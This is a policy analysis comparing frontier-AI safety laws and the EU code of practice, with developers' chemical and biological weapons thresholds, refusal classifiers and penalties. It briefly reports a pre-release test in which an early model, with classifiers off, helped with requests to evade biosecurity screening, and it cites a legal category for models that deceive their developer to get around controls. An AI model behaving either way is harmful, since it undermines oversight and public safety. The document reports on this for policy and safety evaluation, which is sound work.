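Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Article 56 provides for codes of practice that explain how to do this. Signing a code is voluntary. A developer may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, and one that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

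*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states that adhering to the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. A signatory that follows its own framework perfectly could therefore still breach the Act if the framework is too weak. Similarly, under SB 1047, a developer could have followed its protocol and still lost in court. The Commission judged the code adequate in August 2025, but that decision did not cover any company's framework.

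The Commission's list of signatories that month included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, the one that covers weapons. Meta had announced in July that it would not sign, so it has to satisfy Article 55 another way.

The code's entry on weapons, in Appendix 1.4, covers risks from enabling CBRN "attacks or accidents". These include significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors and significantly increasing their potential impact. The entry applies to weapons and related materials at every stage from design to use. It doesn't set a casualty figure, require that the harm come from a single incident, require that the help be expert-level or exclude public information.

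Europe therefore treats most of the hard cases differently. The entry covers the attack that kills 40 people. It also covers beginner-level help given to many people, because that help lowers the barriers to entry. Conventional explosives are still excluded, but signatories must also look for other systemic risks to public safety and security, and a developer might decide that explosives pose one. The European definition is broader than California's but gives less guidance, since applying it depends almost entirely on what "significantly" means.

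Signatories decide in their own frameworks what makes a systemic risk acceptable. Measure 1.1 requires each framework to describe and justify the criteria for that decision. The framework must also outline the safeguards required at each level of risk, and estimate when a model will exceed the highest risk level the developer's models have reached so far. Measure 1.4 requires signatories to give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of the framework being "confirmed". The code's glossary defines this as approval under the applicable governance procedures, which seems to mean the company's own procedures rather than a public authority's.

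Measure 4.1 is more demanding than anything in the American laws. For weapons, a developer must set measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must justify in writing how these tiers ensure that the risk is acceptable, and add a safety margin for errors in its tests, later gains in ability and safeguards that fail.

Suppose a developer sets its next tier at a score of 60 percent on a test of scientific skill. It suspects that its staff have not drawn out everything the model can do, so it adds a safety margin of ten points and treats any model that scores above 50 as having reached the tier. The developer chose the test, the threshold and the margin. Another developer could use an easier test or a smaller margin, and the AI Office would have to read both justifications to find out which company was taking more risk. Measurable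 tiers make this comparison possible, which is a big advantage over a framework that only describes an approach.

Under Measure 4.2, signatories may develop, release or use a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, the developer must take measures such as withholding, restricting or recalling the model, and must also add safeguards and reassess the risks. The European code therefore prohibits developers from proceeding when the risks are unacceptable, but lets them set the test for acceptability. SB 53 has no equivalent to Measure 4.2.

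The code also comes closest to specifying which requests a model should refuse. Measure 7.1 requires developers to list, in their report on each model, the topics on which they intend the model to refuse instructions. But a list of topics doesn't specify which requests within each topic the model should refuse. Two companies could both list "biological weapons" while one company's model answers a question about a dangerous pathogen and the other's declines it. The code does require safeguards robust enough to withstand attempts to get around them, and it gives training a model to refuse as one example.

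The public might not see the list. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Signatories may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. California, by contrast, requires developers to publish a framework but not to give officials the full text. Requiring both publication and full disclosure to officials would be better than either approach alone, and OpenAI's use of one published document for both jurisdictions suggests that this would not be very burdensome.

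### New York and Illinois

New York nearly adopted a stricter law. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred the release of models that pose certain risks. The relevant harm was at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in property damage, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. The bill also required a developer's protocol to be specific enough that the developer or a third party could easily check whether the company had followed it (New York State Senate).

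Governor Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026) repeals the original article and adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. It removes the ban on risky releases and the requirement that a third party be able to check the protocol. It also lowers the casualty threshold from 100 to just over 50, but the threshold now determines only what developers have to write about, instead of triggering a prohibition.

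The amended law is still somewhat stronger than California's. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" its thresholds, so a vague account of a process is less likely to satisfy the law. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the law, and it may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks.

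That rulemaking power probably does not extend to the content of a threshold, since the examples in the text all concern reporting and publication. In May 2026, Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the amendments, introduced another bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). It would require the office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028. He probably would not have needed this bill if the office already had a clear duty to set such standards.

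The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and its ten subjects, and goes back to California's weaker verb, "approaches". Its main addition is a requirement for yearly independent compliance audits of large frontier developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* identifies it as the first American law to require such audits.

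The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must let the auditor see unredacted versions of what it publishes, but it can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

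The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the section of the act containing the framework duty, and assess the company's internal controls. The act does not require the auditor to judge whether the thresholds are in the right place. An audit could therefore expose a developer that skipped its own tests, but a developer that set a lax threshold and kept to it would pass.

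| | Weapons harm | Duty on thresholds | Outside checks | Start of framework duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident involving expert-level help | Describe how the developer "approaches" them | No audit | 1 January 2026 |
| New York (RAISE Act, amended) | Same as California | Describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them | No audit | 1 January 2027 |
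| Illinois | Same as California | Same as California | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 | 1 January 2028 |
| EU code | Enabling CBRN attacks or accidents, with no casualty figure | Set measurable tiers and justify them in writing | Outside testing of models, with exceptions | August 2025, when the AI Act's duties began to apply to new models |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in these laws and in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, on implementing and publishing safety frameworks. John Bailey defends that approach in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, so lawmakers should begin by requiring transparency. His argument supports leaving testing methods to developers, but it does not justify leaving "expert-level assistance" undefined. Legislators could say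 whose expertise they mean, and whether they are judging the quality of the help or its effect, without prescribing any technology.

### Models below the computing threshold

New York and Illinois copied SB 53's revenue test and its threshold of 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer, so a company can't stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages.

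In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, by contrast, contains an estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 operations, thirteen times the legal threshold, for a model that was "probably Mythos 5", one of Anthropic's most capable. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models have typically been too high.

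A model below the threshold is not legally a frontier model, however capable it is. SB 53 does not require its developer to cover it in a framework or publish a transparency report for it, and encourages but does not require reporting of incidents that involve it. Any danger the model poses also falls outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires a frontier model. Newsom's 2024 objection that smaller models might be as dangerous as large ones looks stronger now than it did when he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold.

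Anthropic may still be covered by the law. A company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained, or started to train, a single model above the threshold, and Kaplan's word "most" implies that at least one of the year's Claude models was above it. Anthropic would then need a framework for that model. The smaller models may also have safeguards, since a developer can apply its framework to every model it makes.

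It is less clear whether California could penalise Anthropic for breaking its framework with a smaller model. SB 53 requires a framework that "applies to the large frontier developer's frontier models", so a promise about other models may be legally voluntary, even in the same document. Anthropic might still violate the law by falsely stating in public that it had kept the promise, because SB 53 separately prohibits materially misleading statements about compliance with the framework.

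The EU threshold covers more models. The AI Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that create systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that figure. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would presumptively fall under the European law but under none of the three state laws.

A fixed computing threshold can also exclude increasingly capable models as training becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train one year could be matched the next year with exactly 10^26. The laws cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so they would not cover the second model.

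California's legislature expected to revisit the number. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must favour tests that a company can apply before it begins training and that outsiders can verify. A company can easily apply a computing power test before training, but outsiders are less able to verify the result if they have been overestimating computing power for years, as Kaplan's account suggests.

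The department's yearly review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk or developers' thresholds. Its recommendations could change which companies must write a framework, but not how dangerous a model may be under the framework.

### Marking the laws against enforced self-regulation

The table below applies the steps of Braithwaite's model, together with the rights for outsiders that he and Ayres added, to each text.

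| Step | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer must write its own rules on listed subjects | Yes | Yes, from 2027 | Yes, from 2028 | Yes, if it signs |
| Public minimum standard, beyond naming the harm | No | No | No | Partly |
| Public body must approve the rules before they take effect | No | No | No | No |
| Outsiders can comment first, see what the regulator sees, and sue | No | No | No | No |
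| Independent compliance unit that must report when management overrules it | No | No | No | Partly |
| Public agency does its own inspections | No | No | No, private auditors check compliance | Partly |
| State can punish a breach of the rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Indirectly, through the AI Act |

The EU code is rated "partly" on minimum standards because it requires measurable tiers, a safety margin and a "state-of-the-art" framework. The state-of-the-art requirement depends in part on the industry itself, because the code's glossary defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, and best practice as what the providers of these models accept among themselves. If the leading developers all set lax thresholds, the standard would probably weaken too.

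The code treats a developer as having met its duty to assign responsibility for risk if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk is not also in charge of research or products. This provides some of the independence Braithwaite wanted for compliance units. But no text requires this executive to tell the regulator when the chief executive has overruled a warning, whereas Braithwaite would have made it a crime for the head of compliance not to do so. California and Illinois protect employees who choose to report serious dangers. This is useful, but it depends on someone being willing to risk their career.

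SB 53 makes developers write rules and lets the state punish them for breaking those rules, but it omits the approval step that Braithwaite placed between the two. A framework becomes binding in California because the developer adopted it. Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) explains that the attorney general enforces the law. The attorney general would have to start from whatever thresholds the company chose. Even the oil-storage plans in Braithwaite's article, which no official reviewed in advance, needed an engineer's certificate, and California requires nothing comparable.

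The EU comes closer to approval, because the AI Office receives the complete framework before a new model is released. A signatory must confirm its framework at least two weeks before the release and send the office a copy within five business days of doing so. If the company uses the latest permitted dates, the office has about a week to read it. The report on the model itself is due by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the developer has submitted an interim report and the office accepts that it is acting in good faith. The code does not require the developer to wait for a reply to either document.

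## The weapons thresholds developers have written

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep two documents on catastrophic risk, a voluntary policy and a framework written for regulators. To comply with SB 53, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and kept its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, as a statement of what it considers best practice. OpenAI (2026) made a similar division in May. Its *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties.

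Only the legal frameworks are clearly binding in California. Anthropic's voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with existential threats as one example. SB 53's casualty figures appear only in its compliance document. The voluntary policies are still worth reading closely because they show how the companies want to make these decisions and in places go further than the law requires.

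### Thresholds for helping novices

A model crosses Anthropic's lower weapons threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain, and to deploy, chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic technical background.

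OpenAI's Tier 2, with its novice standard and its baseline of 2021 tools, applies to nearly the same person as Anthropic's threshold. But OpenAI's test covers only whether the novice could create a known threat, while Anthropic's wording also includes deploying it. A model that helped someone make a weapon but not deploy it would meet OpenAI's threshold and arguably not Anthropic's. Anthropic also states no baseline for this threshold in the current version, although in 2023 it compared its models with search engines and textbooks.

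OpenAI's examples for each tier show how much help it tolerates before Tier 2. A Tier 1 model may give "step-by-step procedural guidance with specific parameters" and troubleshoot common failures without being asked. A Tier 2 model gives help similar to a conversation with an expert, which makes "accurate and successful troubleshooting" possible. Competent testers could easily disagree about which description fits a given model.

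OpenAI's summary of severe harm mentions more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage but omits the serious injuries that SB 53 also counts. This may only be shorthand, since OpenAI says elsewhere in the document that it covers catastrophic risks as California defines them.

### Thresholds for helping experts

A model crosses Anthropic's higher threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist to develop and deploy a novel weapon capable of consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. The team might, for example, have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. There are perhaps a few hundred such specialists in the world. The baseline for comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

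Anthropic changed this test in May 2026. *CB Threat Models* restates the earlier version from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report on tests and safeguards that Anthropic published with the model. Under that version, a model had to "significantly help" expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new version requires less damage but more help, so it isn't obvious whether a given model would meet it sooner or later than before.

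A model reaches OpenAI's Tier 3 if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle for a biological threat without human intervention. The second criterion covers known, regulated agents as well as novel ones. Anthropic's higher threshold has no equivalent to the second criterion, because it applies only when a human team is developing a novel weapon.

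The consequences of crossing a threshold also differ. At its lower threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include classifiers, access controls and security against theft. At the higher one, it promises to extend protections at least as strong to more uses of the model, and to send policymakers recommendations on detecting and responding to the most concerning threats. It recommends considerably more for the industry as a whole, including safeguards that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably get around, but says it cannot commit unconditionally to following those recommendations alone.

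OpenAI's rule is that it will not release a model whose risk after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels. The two upper levels in its *Preparedness Framework*, High and Critical, correspond to Tiers 2 and 3. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

### Radiological and nuclear weapons

Both companies concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, although the laws also name radiological and nuclear weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic still defined its threshold as significant help with "CBRN weapons", which covers all four kinds. The two weapons thresholds in its current voluntary policy leave out radiological and nuclear weapons, but according to Anthropic's announcement, its compliance framework covers them. OpenAI includes radiological and nuclear weapons in its risk category and says it is still developing ways to assess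 them, but it defines Tiers 2 and 3 only by chemical and biological threats.

The testing group METR explains a similar choice in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers that draws mainly on the EU code. The template leaves out nuclear weapons because attackers would struggle to acquire the material even with a model's help, and radiological weapons because METR expects them to kill relatively few people.

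The nuclear argument is persuasive, but the radiological one fits SB 53 poorly. Under that California law, a catastrophic risk can involve more than $1 billion in property damage and no deaths, and contaminating part of a city centre could plausibly cost that much. A developer that excludes radiological weapons because they would kill few people has not addressed the property damage part of the definition.

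| | Who gets help | How much help | Weapons | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lower threshold | People with a basic technical background | "Significantly help" | Chemical and biological, with potential for catastrophic damage | Classifiers, access controls and security |
| Anthropic, higher threshold | A well-funded team | Replaces a world-leading specialist | Novel chemical and biological, on the scale of COVID-19 or worse | The same protections for more uses, and advice to policymakers |
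| OpenAI, Tier 2 | People with a basic relevant background | "Meaningful" help beyond the tools of 2021 | Known chemical and biological | No release until the remaining risk is acceptable |
| OpenAI, Tier 3 | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Enables a novel threat, or completes the whole cycle | Novel threats, or regulated biological agents | As for Tier 2, with safeguards during development under the voluntary framework |
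| METR's template | Non-experts | "Significantly increases the likelihood of success" | Chemical and biological, with over 100 deaths | Identity checks, monitoring, trained refusals and filters |

### Other developers

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. These four set quite different weapons thresholds in the versions they published in 2025.

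Google DeepMind asked whether a model gave people with low to medium resources enough uplift to increase expected harm on a severe scale. Meta reserved its highest level for a model that would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario, and said it would stop developing such a model. It placed a model that gave significant uplift without enabling the whole scenario one level lower, and would not release it. Microsoft graded models from low to critical and required further safeguards for those rated high or critical.

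xAI took the most unusual approach, because it set a limit on answers to restricted queries. It would deploy a system only if the system answered fewer than 1 in 20 of them. This is far easier to check than "significant" uplift, but it depends entirely on which queries xAI puts in the test.

### How a company decides that a model has crossed the line

Until October 2024, Anthropic named its tests in advance. It then switched to requiring an argument that a model was far enough from the threshold, because its most accurate tests were changing too often for the board to approve each one. Anthropic still says it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will settle whether a model is far enough away, and concedes that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final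 judgment.

OpenAI starts with tests that it can run cheaply on many models, using harmless tasks as proxies for dangerous ones. A score above a level set in advance suggests, but does not prove, that a model has reached a new tier, and a lower score can help rule that out. OpenAI then looks at further evidence, such as expensive tests by outside organisations and attempts by human experts to extract dangerous help. The final decision is a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence.

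OpenAI also sensibly treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, since users may later find better techniques.

### One result on both sides of the line

Suppose a company recruits novices with science degrees for a harmless laboratory task that resembles one step in making a weapon. One group works with the tools available in 2021, and 10 percent succeed. A second group also has the company's model, with its safeguards switched off, and 25 percent succeed. The model raises the success rate by 15 percentage points, to 2.5 times the first group's rate, but three-quarters of the people who use it still fail.

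A model meets OpenAI's Tier 2 threshold only if it gives meaningful help that "enables" novices to create a threat. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the equivalent threshold in the voluntary framework doesn't specify whether this means 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. A model that helped an extra 150 people in every 1,000 has probably met the threshold if enabling some novices is enough, but has not if the typical novice must succeed.

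Anthropic's "significantly help" threshold covers everything from creating or obtaining a weapon to deploying it. The wording sounds easier to satisfy, since a 2.5-fold increase is significant in any ordinary sense, but the study covered only one step. Anthropic's staff could reasonably conclude that they can infer little from the result about the other steps.

The result for the whole process depends on what the company assumes about the other steps. If there are five equally difficult steps, and success at each is independent, a novice without the model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of completing all five (0.1^5). With the model, the chance is about 1 in 1,000, which is almost 100 times higher but still low. If the model helps with only one of the five steps, success becomes only 2.5 times as likely. Companies could reach opposite decisions from the same calculation, depending on whether they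 care about relative or absolute risk.

The baseline can also change the answer. If a third group used a competitor's chatbot and 22 percent of its members succeeded, the company's own model would add only 3 points over that group. OpenAI's 2021 baseline rules out this comparison, but a developer whose framework measured risk relative to competitors could use it to stay below its threshold.

The size of the study can also affect whether a company decides that a model has crossed the threshold. If each group has 40 people, and 4 succeed without the model and 10 with it, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from about −1 to +31 percentage points, so the result is consistent with the model making no difference. A company that requires proof of uplift would say that the model has not crossed the threshold, while one that acts whenever it cannot rule uplift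 out would treat the model as if it had. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval narrows to roughly 10 to 20 points. The companies would then agree that there is uplift, but could still disagree about whether it is "meaningful".

Some novices succeeded without the model, so it did not uniquely enable anything and would probably not reach the highest level under Meta's 2025 wording. It could still reach the level below. The study would be irrelevant to xAI's limit, which concerns how often the finished system answers restricted queries. If that system answered 3 in 100, it would pass, however much it had helped the novices before xAI added safeguards.

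All of these companies could be acting in good faith and would still disagree, because their thresholds don't specify how much extra risk is too much. SB 53 leaves that same question to them.

### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

Companies have tended to err on the side of caution when unsure whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution in May 2025. It had already decided to apply them to its next most advanced model whether or not that model needed them, partly so that they would be ready when a model did, and partly to start improving them through use.

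Two months later, OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent, a model that could operate a web browser and other tools, as High in biology and chemistry, according to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*. Google made a similar precautionary finding for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. OpenAI has since written in its legal framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had.

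METR's template turns these three decisions into a test: a developer presumes that a model has reached the weapons tier if it scores about as well on biological benchmarks as the three models did. This is much more concrete than "significantly increases the likelihood of success". But nobody had shown that the three models met the threshold, so the template draws the line where three companies became worried. METR would let a developer drop the presumption if better evidence, such as a study of novices in a real laboratory, suggested that the model had not reached the tier.

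More recent models have kept the same safeguards, and developers now also have to consider whether these models reach the higher thresholds. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 and judged the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons to be "very low but not negligible" with its protections in place, according to *CB Threat Models*. *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as High for biological and chemical capabilities in November. Neither was rated Critical in that category, although both were for cybersecurity.

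OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for tests of High and Critical biological capability. Some are very new. In one, described in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the model had to predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments from seven academics. In another, from the outside group Sequitur Research, the model carried out parts of a simulated laboratory workflow on harmless organisms. These tests look relevant to Tier 3, which covers novel threats and work without human help. OpenAI calls them exploratory, so it would consider a good score but not treat it as decisive.

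### From threshold to refusal

If the company in the example decides that its model has crossed the threshold, its framework requires safeguards, and its staff have to work out which requests the model should answer and which it should refuse. Under Anthropic's policy, the company would have to maintain the ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors did, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes.

The company also has a usage policy for its customers, which can be much broader than the threshold. Anthropic's policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Weapons of Mass Destruction Development*, prohibits developing high-yield explosives as well as all four kinds of CBRN weapon and their precursors. It therefore bans using Claude for the truck bomb that SB 53 leaves out and for the radiological weapon that Anthropic's own voluntary thresholds leave out.

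A usage policy is written for people, so the company needs another document to describe how the model should behave. Anthropic calls its version a constitution, and OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec. Employees use the document to guide training, in which the model learns from examples and feedback to decline some requests and answer others. The company can also try to remove dangerous knowledge from the model altogether. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists filtering the training data and making a trained model "unlearn" material among the common methods.

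Because users can sometimes get around a model's training, Anthropic adds classifiers. In 2024 it described a plan for two sets. The first would check prompts and answers in real time, updating its score as the model wrote each word. The second, slower set would examine conversations more thoroughly afterwards. Staff would also look for jailbreaks, or ways around the safeguards, and patch them quickly.

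The refusal line becomes a number at this stage. For example, a classifier might give each answer a danger score between 0 and 1, and the company might block everything above 0.8. An answer about how a pathogen spreads that scored 0.7 would reach the user. If an engineer lowered the cutoff to 0.6, the same user would get a refusal, even though the company had changed nothing in its framework, usage policy or constitution. A lower cutoff blocks more of the dangerous answers, but also more answers to students and doctors.

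The threshold can also differ between users. Anthropic exempts some trusted customers from its classifiers. In 2024 it planned to judge applicants by their overall trustworthiness and how beneficial their work was. A vaccine laboratory might therefore get an answer that a student cannot. There are good reasons for this, but it means a private company also decides who may access dangerous knowledge.

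The law covers some of these layers more fully than others. In its endorsement of SB 53, Anthropic described developers as publicly accountable for the commitments in their frameworks. The table shows how much of the process leading to a refusal this accountability covers in California.

| Layer | Can the public see it? | Duty under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Yes, apart from redactions | Describe the approach to it, and follow what the framework says |
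| Evaluation results | In summary | Summarise them in a transparency report |
| Usage policy | Yes | Publish general restrictions on use |
| Constitution or model specification | Yes, by the company's choice | None, unless the framework refers to it |
| Training examples and classifier cutoffs | Mostly not | None, unless the framework makes a promise about them |
| Exemptions for trusted users | In general terms | None, unless the framework makes a promise about them |

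Under the EU code, signatories also send the AI Office a list of refused topics, but neither system requires developers to publish the exact point at which they refuse a question. A regulator could examine those cutoffs in confidence, without helping attackers.

An outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows why the separate layers matter. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before the public release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of versions of the model with different safeguards switched on. One set of requests asked for help evading biosecurity screening. With all production safeguards active, the model refused these requests throughout the assessment. With OpenAI's classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused them, although earlier models had refused in similar tests.

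SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test even without classifiers. This is encouraging evidence that outside testing can improve a model before release. It also shows that the product as a whole had appeared to work even though training had failed to produce the intended refusals, so a regulator that tested only the finished product would have missed the weakness. No law required OpenAI to make this correction, and the capability rating would have been the same without it.

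### An independent assessment of the frameworks

The research organisation SaferAI has made the most detailed comparison of what the companies promise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each score, they recorded a quotation from the framework, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement.

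Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would score 54 percent. The table breaks the result down by the four subjects the criteria cover.

| Subject | Median score | Score from copying the best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
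| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The last row concerns thresholds most directly, and the low score in its final column suggests that no company has a good solution for the others to copy. But in governance, a company could adopt much better practices right away because others already have them. For example, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, while Anthropic scored 75 percent.

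Stelling and colleagues wanted each company to first define its risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm it would accept. The company would then choose a measurable sign of danger and a measurable standard for its safeguards. In the example of the novices, it might say that once more than 20 percent succeed at the task, its classifiers must block at least 99 percent of a fixed set of dangerous requests. It would also have to show why those two numbers keep the risk within its tolerance. An outsider could then check both numbers and see whether the company later relaxed them. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its tolerance.

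The overall percentages need careful interpretation. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a framework contained a commitment, not its quality or whether the company kept it. They acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgment. Their criteria come from a proposal by Siméon Campos and others, and Campos is also one of the assessors, so a different team might have chosen different criteria. A young industry would also probably score badly against aviation. The scores predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026 and the legal framework OpenAI published in May. OpenAI was also rewriting its voluntary framework by August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

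The findings about wording depend less on the choice of ideal. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to important actions, including pausing development. Several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. Stelling and colleagues also noted that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework under SB 53. A developer that promised only to "consider" a pause could discuss one briefly and then release its model without breaking that promise.

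## What happens when a developer breaks or rewrites its own rules

A safety framework binds a developer only if someone can punish it for ignoring the framework. In California, only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty under SB 53. In the European Union, the Commission and its AI Office could begin enforcing the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

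### What California can punish

SB 53 lets the Attorney General, currently Rob Bonta, seek a civil penalty from a large frontier developer that does any of four things:

- fails to publish or send a document that the law requires;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

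The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill's amendments. FPF's *California’s SB 53* notes that they also removed the Attorney General's power to make regulations and asked the Department of Technology for recommendations instead. The Attorney General therefore cannot issue a rule defining an adequate weapons threshold. If he thinks a company has broken its framework, he has to persuade a judge.

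The ban on false statements has a good-faith defence, which exempts a statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a manager misreads a log, and the company announces that it ran every weapons test its framework promised when its staff had skipped one. The defence may excuse the announcement, but it does not excuse the skipped test, because it covers only statements and failing to comply with the framework is a separate violation.

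Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The narrow definition of an incident covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and stolen model weights or loss of control over a model only if someone is killed or injured. Deception is the only category that doesn't require actual harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Assembly analysis lists the limit to actual harm as another of the amendments.

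Developers also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, but the summaries are now confidential.

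### Whistleblowers

Employees are the most likely to know that a company has skipped a test or ignored its result. SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates.

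The whistleblower protection applies only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the late amendments that narrowed eligibility, and the Assembly analysis confirms that legislators removed contractors. This is a serious omission for weapons risk because developers often hire outside biologists and chemists to test their models. A virologist on a three-month contract who discovers that the refusal classifier doesn't work is not protected, although an employee who tunes the classifier probably is.

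"Illusion" is too strong, though. California's general whistleblower statute already protects any employee who tells the government about a suspected violation of law, so an engineer outside the safety team could still report the company for violating its framework. That engineer is less protected when the company has broken no rule, for example because it followed a framework with a dangerously lax threshold.

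### How much the penalties matter

For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.005 percent of revenue, or about 26 minutes of sales. The EU's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For the same developer, that maximum would be $600 million, or about eleven days of sales.

Suppose the company's framework requires it to hold back a new model until its weapons safeguards pass a test. If that takes another month and the delay costs 5 percent of that month's revenue, the company loses about $83 million. In California, a company that cared only about money would release the model early even if it were certain to pay the maximum penalty, unless the state could prove more than 80 separate violations. SB 53 does not specify whether a breach that lasts 80 days counts as one violation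 or 80.

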